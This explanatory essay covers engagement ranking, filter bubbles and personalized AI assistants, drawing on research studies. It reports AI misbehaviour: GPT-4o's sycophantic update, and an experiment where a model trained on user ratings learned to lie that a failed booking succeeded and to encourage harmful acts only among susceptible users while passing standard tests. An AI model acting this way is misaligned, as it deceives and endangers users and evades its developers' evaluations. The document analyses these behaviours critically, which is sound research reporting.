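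Suppose half of a platform's users find quiz clips very hard to resist (*p* = 0.9) and celebrity gossip easy to leave (*p* = 0.3), and the other half are the reverse. With *v*, *q* and *W* as at the starting point, these are the averages across all users:

| What the platform shows | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz clips to everyone | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Whichever kind each person finds harder to resist | 14.0 | 1.0 |
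| Whichever kind each person finds easier to leave | 5.4 | 9.6 |

Both personalized versions need the same knowledge of each user. Using that knowledge to maximize engagement reduces the benefit by about four-fifths, while using it to maximize benefit raises the benefit by about four-fifths. But to maximize benefit, the platform would have to know what benefits people, which it can't learn from session lengths.

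### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what people engage with to what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to record the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had selected for each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. These provide a baseline, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

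Participants then judged all these tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. These are the average differences between the engagement ranking and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
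| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking selected, so engagement contained some information about what they wanted. But it was misleading for political tweets, where the ranking selected ones that people wanted less than those they would have seen without it. The political tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

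Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each reader from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the reader most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed with fewer opposing views.

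This side effect may be partly due to the small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had selected. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

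The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study compared feeds at only one time. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study that found a similar pattern in a different sample. It surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their ranked feeds with posts from accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. People reply to things that annoy them, and the ranking counts replies as a sign of interest.

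### What platforms learned from other signals

Most large platforms also use quality scores, which rate a post or video the same way for every viewer. These scores might lower the rank of clickbait, for example. A quality score is in effect a small population model that corrects an individual one.

Some of these corrections reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality scores from the ranking for one group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues report both cases from company accounts and leaked documents. An experiment that lasts only a few weeks can therefore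 favour the wrong version, even for a company that cares only about engagement.

Another useful signal is who engages with a post. Several platforms found that posts popular with people who usually disagree with each other tend to be higher quality. This is also population data, but it measures agreement across groups instead of total activity.

Five of the seven platforms asked some users about particular posts and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform's predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2, so they explained about 4% of the variation. People also answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and on five-point scales they rarely choose anything below four. The predictions can still be useful. When Facebook used predicted answers about whether political posts were "worth your time" in a 15-day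 test, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Rarely used controls can help in the same way. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post and used the predictions in its ranking. The "worth your time" measure rose 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell 8% to 10%.

Companies have had much less success measuring whether people are better off. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after major ranking changes in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the changes and those who had gone without them for six months. Even large ranking changes usually move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. That could mean ranking hardly affects well-being, or that its effects are concentrated in a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos. Such cases would barely change the average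 over all users.

### Whether people prefer ranked feeds

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that people use the alternatives less. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users turned the ranked feed off. On Facebook, the chronological feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, partly because the ordinary ranking uses quality scores as well as engagement.

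Time spent can't settle the question, because critics dispute whether it reflects benefit. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people would spend less time on a feed if it were less useful, but also if it were easier to leave. It also doesn't mean much that few people change a setting. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

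The small overall preference in the Twitter study is better evidence for the defenders, because people stated it when asked. Almost anyone would also prefer Netflix's recommendations to random titles, and a company would struggle to show it had done much better than that. If Netflix recommended the documentaries people say they mean to watch and more of them cancelled their subscriptions, it would be hard to tell whether their stated wishes were wrong or the company had stopped exploiting a weakness.

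Paying for a subscription is a more deliberate choice than watching the next episode, so renewals should be a better measure than viewing time. But people forget to cancel, and a monthly payment is almost no help in identifying which recommendation was at fault.

### The GPT-4o update

AI assistants can have this problem even without a feed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

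OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals, much as a platform combines weighted signals to rank posts. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

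Replacing behavioural signals with explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, doesn't solve the problem, because people rate an answer when they read it, before they know whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also noted that one default can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users, but a lack of personalization didn't cause the sycophancy. An individual preference model trained on the same ratings could have flattered each user more skilfully.

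OpenAI's tests before the release mostly missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

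This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Training on simulated approval

An experiment can isolate the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, talk to users simulated by other language models, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, and repeated the process several times.

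In one setting, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement.

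Most real people probably wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

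Some simple arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose 98 users in 100 give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the opposite:

| Assistant's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.96 |
| Encouraging with everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouraging only with the two who reward it | 1.00 |

An assistant that can't tell users apart gets its highest average rating by being honest. If it can tell them apart, it can raise that average slightly by exploiting two of them. The increase is so small that the company would be unlikely to notice.

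A shared reward model can limit manipulation aimed at particular people, an advantage unrelated to its accuracy. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant trained on paid raters' judgements usually has no information about which rater will judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but not ones aimed at a particular person's weaknesses. They expect targeted manipulation to get worse if developers train separate add-on weights for each user.

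Common safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it was as much as three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

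The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. In another setting, which they acknowledge was unrealistic, people who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then gave higher ratings. The models were small by current standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiment shows what training on approval can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how often this happens in practice.

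### Which incentives differ for assistants

A social network that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. A company that sells an assistant by subscription earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and pays for the computing. It also has a reason to finish tasks quickly, since people who need ten messages to book a hotel may switch to a competitor. Netflix also sells subscriptions, but it tunes its recommendations to keep members watching because people who stop watching tend to cancel. An assistant's maker has a similar reason to value frequent use, and if it sold advertising, it would have the same reason as a social network to keep people there longer.

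Errands also have results that a company can check. An airline's records show whether a flight was booked, and they are more reliable than the word of a passenger whom the assistant may have misled. In the booking experiment, such a check would have exposed the lie, but not the attempts to talk people out of travelling.

Completing the task is only part of what the principal wants. In the phone tests, the best assistant completed most of the steps but got every detail right in fewer than half of the tasks. A developer who rewarded only completed bookings would encourage the assistant to guess, because asking the user a question delays the booking and may prevent it. Automatic judges don't solve this problem, since some give answers credit just for mentioning facts about the user.

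Advice and conversation resemble a social media feed, because they have no natural end and nobody can easily check the result. People judge an answer within seconds, when agreement is pleasant and they haven't yet seen the consequences. An assistant that books a hotel could ask for feedback after the trip instead of at booking, but few people would answer.

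## Filter bubbles and feedback loops

Even a company that could measure benefit perfectly would have a problem with its data, because it learns what people want from their choices, and people mostly choose from what the company has shown them. Critics fear that this feedback loop creates a filter bubble, in which each person sees an ever narrower range of content.

The activist Eli Pariser introduced the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Search engines and social networks had begun to use each person's past behaviour to choose what to show them, so two people who typed the same words into Google could get different results. Pariser noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. He argued that people don't choose to enter such a bubble and can't see what it leaves out, and that democracy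 suffers when citizens no longer share the same facts.

### Three separate claims

The filter bubble argument combines three claims: that personalization narrows what a person sees, that it changes what the person wants or believes, and that it drives groups apart. Any of them could be true without the others. A keen cyclist whose feed fills with cycling videos sees less variety, but may have the same interests as before. A feed could also move everyone's opinions in the same direction without driving groups apart.

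Narrowing, changes in belief and polarization also need different evidence. Records of what a site displayed can show narrowing, but only with a comparison, since the person might have picked the same things unaided. Measuring changes in belief requires surveys before and after, and measuring polarization requires surveys of more than one group. *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (2025), which describes two experiments with news recommenders in Germany and the United States, notes that studies since Pariser's book cast doubt on the idea that recommenders mostly create uniform surroundings. It adds that researchers had still not established whether filtering news by ideology causes polarization.

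### How a loop narrows a list

Lena likes comedies slightly more than documentaries. From a list with equal numbers of each, she picks a comedy 60% of the time, or 1.5 comedies for every documentary. When a list holds more of one kind, she picks that kind more often simply because there is more of it:

$$\frac{\text{comedies picked}}{\text{documentaries picked}} = 1.5 \times \frac{\text{comedies shown}}{\text{documentaries shown}}$$

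Suppose a streaming service fills each month's list in the proportions that she picked the month before:

| Month | Comedies on the list | Comedies among her picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 88% |

Each month the service shows a list, Lena picks from it, and the service treats her picks as a measure of her taste. Her taste never changes, but the documentaries gradually disappear from the list. The service's forecasts also look quite accurate, because she picks mostly comedies.

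The service could avoid the error by comparing her picks with what it showed her. In month 3 she picks about 3.4 comedies per documentary from a list that has 2.25 comedies per documentary. Dividing 3.4 by 2.25 gives 1.5, her real preference. The service could also keep a fifth of every list evenly split between comedies and documentaries, whatever she picked before. The share of comedies on the list would then level off at about 76%.

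Chance can start a loop even when the person has no preference. Suppose Omar likes both kinds equally, and the service updates his list after every pick, showing each kind in proportion to one plus the number of times he has picked it. If his first pick is a comedy, two-thirds of the next list will be comedies. This process is called a Pólya urn. In the long run, his list is equally likely to settle at any share of comedies from 0 to 100%, so he has a 40% chance of a list that is at least four-fifths one kind. Across thousands of people like Omar, the lists would still average half comedies, so the company would see nothing unusual in its totals. Early luck had a similar effect on whole populations in the Music Lab experiment.

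Both examples assume that people pick only from the list and never get bored. A person who searches for documentaries, or complains that there aren't any, gives the service information that the loop can't produce.

### Simulating a whole community

Real recommenders also learn from other users, so a feedback loop can change how similar people are to one another. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users. The benefit each user got from each item was fixed. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item that was new to them.

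The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with one that recommended at random and an ideal one that had access to how much each user would truly benefit from each item. The ordinary ones used popularity, item descriptions, the choices of a user's friends, or matrix factorization. In one version of the simulation, the recommenders were trained once, on 50 steps of behaviour without recommendations. In the other, they were retrained after every step, so they increasingly learned from choices they had influenced.

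Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two people who each chose ten films, four of them the same, would score 4/16, or 0.25. Some similarity is desirable, because people with the same tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore compared each pair's score with the score those two users would have had under the ideal recommender.

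After a single round of learning, users with similar profiles became slightly more alike than the ideal, then returned to it. With repeated learning, all four ordinary recommenders made these users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in benefit. Random pairs of users also became too alike. The popularity-based recommender affected them most, and the one based on item descriptions affected them least. Users who benefited less generally resembled their nearest neighbour more.

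Pariser feared that people would each see a different world, while these users saw too much of the same one. Chaney and colleagues suggest that both kinds of narrowing may arise when a system relies too heavily on what it has already learned and explores too little.

The result depends on several assumptions. Users' tastes are fixed, so the simulation can show changes in behaviour but not in what people want. To be chosen, an item in tenth place has to appeal to a user more than six times as much as the one in first place, although the researchers report that other settings gave similar results. Users must choose something at every step, and they can find items the system didn't recommend only among new releases mixed into the list. The recommenders also make the same mistake as Lena's service by ignoring what they showed. When the researchers tried correcting for this, users benefited more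 and became less alike.

*T-RECS* (2021), a software package for such simulations, includes a repeat of the experiment with 400 runs per recommender instead of ten, which produced a similar pattern. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the original description was ambiguous in places and the developers tried many readings, then chose the one that best matched the published results. When they let the simulated creators adapt their content to users' choices, each creator's output became less varied under every recommender, even the random one. Some narrowing can therefore come from creators, without any personalization.

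Real ratings show how a feedback loop could begin. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) examined ratings of action and romance films by 981 men and 278 women on MovieLens. The women's choices were evenly divided between the two genres, while 72% of the men's were action films. Methods that match similar users or similar films recommended a larger share of action films to both groups than they had chosen, probably because most of the similar users were men. Two forms of matrix factorization instead moved the men's recommendations towards an even split. Whether an individual model exaggerates the majority's taste therefore depends partly on its method.

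### What people see

*Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), one of the first field studies of filter bubbles, also used MovieLens. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues measured the variety of films by the descriptive tags that users had given them. The films that the site recommended to people became slightly less varied over time. But people who followed the recommendations narrowed their viewing less than people who ignored them, and they rated the films they watched more highly. Because people chose whether to follow the recommendations, the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result shows why a decline in variety isn't enough to establish that a recommender caused it, as people's viewing may narrow anyway.

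YouTube faces much more serious accusations, particularly that it leads viewers towards political extremes. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts that copied real people's viewing to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. They drew 125 viewing histories from an American panel of 87,988 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare.

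Four bots first watched the same 60 videos as a real person, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched that person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a fixed rule: one took the top suggestion beside the current video, one took a random suggestion from the same sidebar, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage. Any difference between the first bot and the others reflects how the person's own choices differed from YouTube's suggestions.

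On average, the bots that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people did. The gap was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. The suggestions were not consistently more or less popular than the videos people chose, so YouTube wasn't simply steering everyone towards popular videos.

The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

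These results contradict the idea that YouTube suggests more extreme videos than its most partisan viewers would choose for themselves. Suggestions still depend on viewing history, since bots that kept watching far-right videos kept getting partisan suggestions in the sidebar. The researchers ran the experiment in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to reduce such content, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Because bots have no opinions, the experiment can't show how the suggestions affect viewers' beliefs.

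### What people come to believe

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether such recommendations polarize people in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, people answered questions about their opinions and returned a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, the site offered four more. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others two did. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

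The slanted suggestions changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but did not substantially change their opinions. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab. That is a very small part of most people's exposure to politics, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a few susceptible people. The first video the researchers assigned did influence people with moderate views, so videos could persuade in this setting.

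Longer trials on Facebook and Instagram reached a similar result. The 2020 trial in which people given a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms also measured their opinions during the American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, report that people on the chronological feed saw more political content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The ordinary Facebook feed had therefore been filtering out some of that mixed material, as Pariser would have predicted. But changing the feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, related trials that reduced reshared posts, or posts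 from people who agreed with the user, didn't change attitudes either.

All these trials took something away from people who had already used the platforms for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so for them the experiment could switch the algorithm on:

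| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an overall measure of political opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no detectable effect. This is probably because the algorithm showed people posts from conservative activists, some people started following those activists, and followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.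 The feedback loop therefore continues after the algorithm is switched off, which may explain why the earlier trials found no effect.

The experiment supports the claim that a feed can change beliefs, but the cause doesn't look like a filter bubble. The algorithm showed Democrats a higher share of conservative posts too, 9.3% of their political content compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed, so in that respect they saw more of the other side. The average shift came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions barely moved. The change also didn't make people more hostile to the opposing party. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than other users. Reweighting the data for such differences didn't alter the result, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

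However, a feed's content can affect hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues describe another experiment on X, in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down people's feeds. This changed how people felt about the other party. The researchers applied the same rule to everyone, so the effect came from the kind of content rather than from personalization.

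### What short trials can't rule out

A simple comparison of two groups of 4,500 people would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.06 standard deviations. Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a week. A trial of that size could not reliably detect one week's shift, but if the shifts added up, they would come to about half a standard deviation in a year. They might also fade as fast as they accumulate, and a one-week trial can't distinguish the two possibilities.

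As with well-being, averages can hide concentrated harm. If one person in a hundred shifted by a standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, and researchers would need to identify the susceptible people in advance to detect the effect in a trial.

Some effects may also reach everyone at once. Politicians and journalists write posts that they expect to rank well, and people who never open X hear about what happened there. In a trial that gives half its participants a different feed, both halves still have the same politicians and newspapers, so the trial can't measure what the country would be like without ranked feeds.

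The evidence therefore counts against the claim that recommenders quickly radicalize large numbers of ordinary users. It is much weaker on whether they change users slowly, radicalize a small number of people, or affect whole societies.

### The loop in an assistant

An assistant with memory can also create a feedback loop. Suppose a traveller with a free afternoon in Lisbon asks for something to do, and goes to the museum the assistant suggests. The assistant stores "enjoys museums", and in Madrid it suggests another. It has no evidence about whether the traveller would have preferred a boat trip, because it never offered one. This is worse than Lena's list, which at least showed some of both kinds. But the traveller can end this loop by telling the assistant in one sentence, and users who can inspect the memory can find the mistake.

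Assistants could also affect how people think about themselves and others. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from earlier days. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. For a third, it received a profile that a language model had written from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and habits.

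People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and found it more competent and more useful. Personalization made almost no difference to these ratings. Average closeness was 4.16 without it, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Personalization also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the chatbot in a test at the end, or to regret what they had shared.

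Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalization. The comparison between groups is sound because the researchers assigned people at random. The effect of exposure is less certain because everyone in the study used a chatbot. Without a chatbot-free group, the researchers couldn't measure how much the ratings would have changed anyway, for instance because the topics differed from day to day or people got used to the questions.

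A few differences between the groups did appear:

- People whose chatbot had memory revealed slightly more about themselves, with 3.3 personal details per conversation compared with 3.0. The number also rose faster from day to day, although they didn't feel that they were sharing more.
- After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a machine knows things about them. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalize probably had more to do with it.
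- By the end, people without personalization and those with memory felt less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice than before. The questionnaire group did not.

The first of these matters most for a feedback loop, because if memory leads people to disclose more, the assistant has more to remember, which may lead them to disclose even more. The effect was small, and the researchers treat the analysis as exploratory.

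The study tested advice about relationships and didn't measure political opinions or the variety of what people read. Akbulut and colleagues review other experiments that test persuasion more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to a person had a small effect compared with using a larger model, training it differently or changing its rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues, by contrast, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones. Tailoring may make a model somewhat more persuasive, but a model that persuades everyone with the same arguments could have a larger effect.

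### Memory and agreement

A more specific worry is that an assistant will use what it knows about people to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o episode that memory can make sycophancy worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people to study two kinds of sycophancy: excessive agreement with the user and adoption of the user's point of view.

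Language models generally became more agreeable when they had information about the user, and the largest increases came from memory profiles, which are short summaries of the user that an assistant stores. Some models became more agreeable even when the added conversations were artificial, so part of the effect may come from having a long context of any kind. Models adopted the user's point of view more often only when they could infer it from the conversations. A more accurate model of the individual user could therefore increase this kind of sycophancy.

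Someone who has often complained about their manager might ask an assistant whether an email from that manager is unfair. An assistant without memory would probably consider both sides, but one with a saved note that this person feels undervalued at work might read the email less charitably. If the person agrees, the assistant strengthens the note and reads the next email even more harshly. If the manager was merely in a hurry, the assistant couldn't learn that from this exchange.

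The consequences may extend beyond the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in a conflict. They add that a model that is both personalized and sycophantic could combine the two effects, though their study didn't vary sycophancy. The same stored fact can be useful or harmful, depending on how the assistant uses it. If the assistant knows that a user is vegetarian, it should suggest different restaurants but not change its account of the evidence on diet and health.

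### Bubbles and sameness

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warned early on that personalized language models "may be the worst of both these worlds" because they could repeat the problems of recommender systems and add their own. They expect feedback loops to narrow what people read and sycophancy to confirm what people already believe. If this happened to enough people, society could split into groups with little in common.

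This warning rests largely on an analogy with social media, and the trials since then make that analogy less alarming. But the analogy may also understate the risk. A recommender can only choose from existing material, which may run out for a person with an unusual belief, while an assistant can write a new argument for that belief whenever the person asks. Kirk and colleagues don't estimate how likely or serious each risk is, and they list benefits alongside the risks.

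One of those benefits is that personalized models could represent more kinds of people than a shared default based on a few raters' preferences. Kirk and colleagues cite an earlier model that favoured Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues showed how uniform language models' defaults are. They gave many models open-ended requests. Each model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly produced variations on two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. Switching to a competitor's assistant may therefore bring much less variety than a person would expect.

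Reducing this sameness can increase the risk of bubbles, because variety between people and variety for each person are different things. Suppose a city has four kinds of restaurant, and each is the favourite of a quarter of its visitors:

| What the assistant suggests | Kinds each person sees | Kinds all visitors see | Suggestions that are a person's favourite kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind to everyone | 1 | 1 | 25% |
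| Each person's favourite kind | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| All four kinds equally | 4 | 4 | 25% |
| Half favourites, half the other three | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Moving from a single default to full personalization serves people much better and brings customers to all four kinds of restaurant, but each visitor still sees only one kind. If the suggestions were opinions about an election, everyone would hear the same view under the default and only their own view under full personalization. Returning to a shared default would restore common ground, but it would also expose everyone to any bias in the default. The two mixed policies avoid both problems, but they suggest a person's favourite less often.

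Personalization may produce less variety between people than the table shows. The figures in the table are for an assistant that knows each person's favourite, but an individual model that relies on other people's data has to estimate it. In the simulations by Chaney and colleagues, such models made even randomly chosen users more alike than their tastes justified.

How much variety is worth giving up depends on the subject. A person loses little by always eating at Italian restaurants, but may lose a lot by hearing only one side of a medical or political question. Where variety matters, an assistant can offer its best guess along with one option it wouldn't expect the person to choose. This adds a line of text, and if the traveller in Madrid takes the boat trip, the assistant learns something it couldn't have learned from another museum visit.
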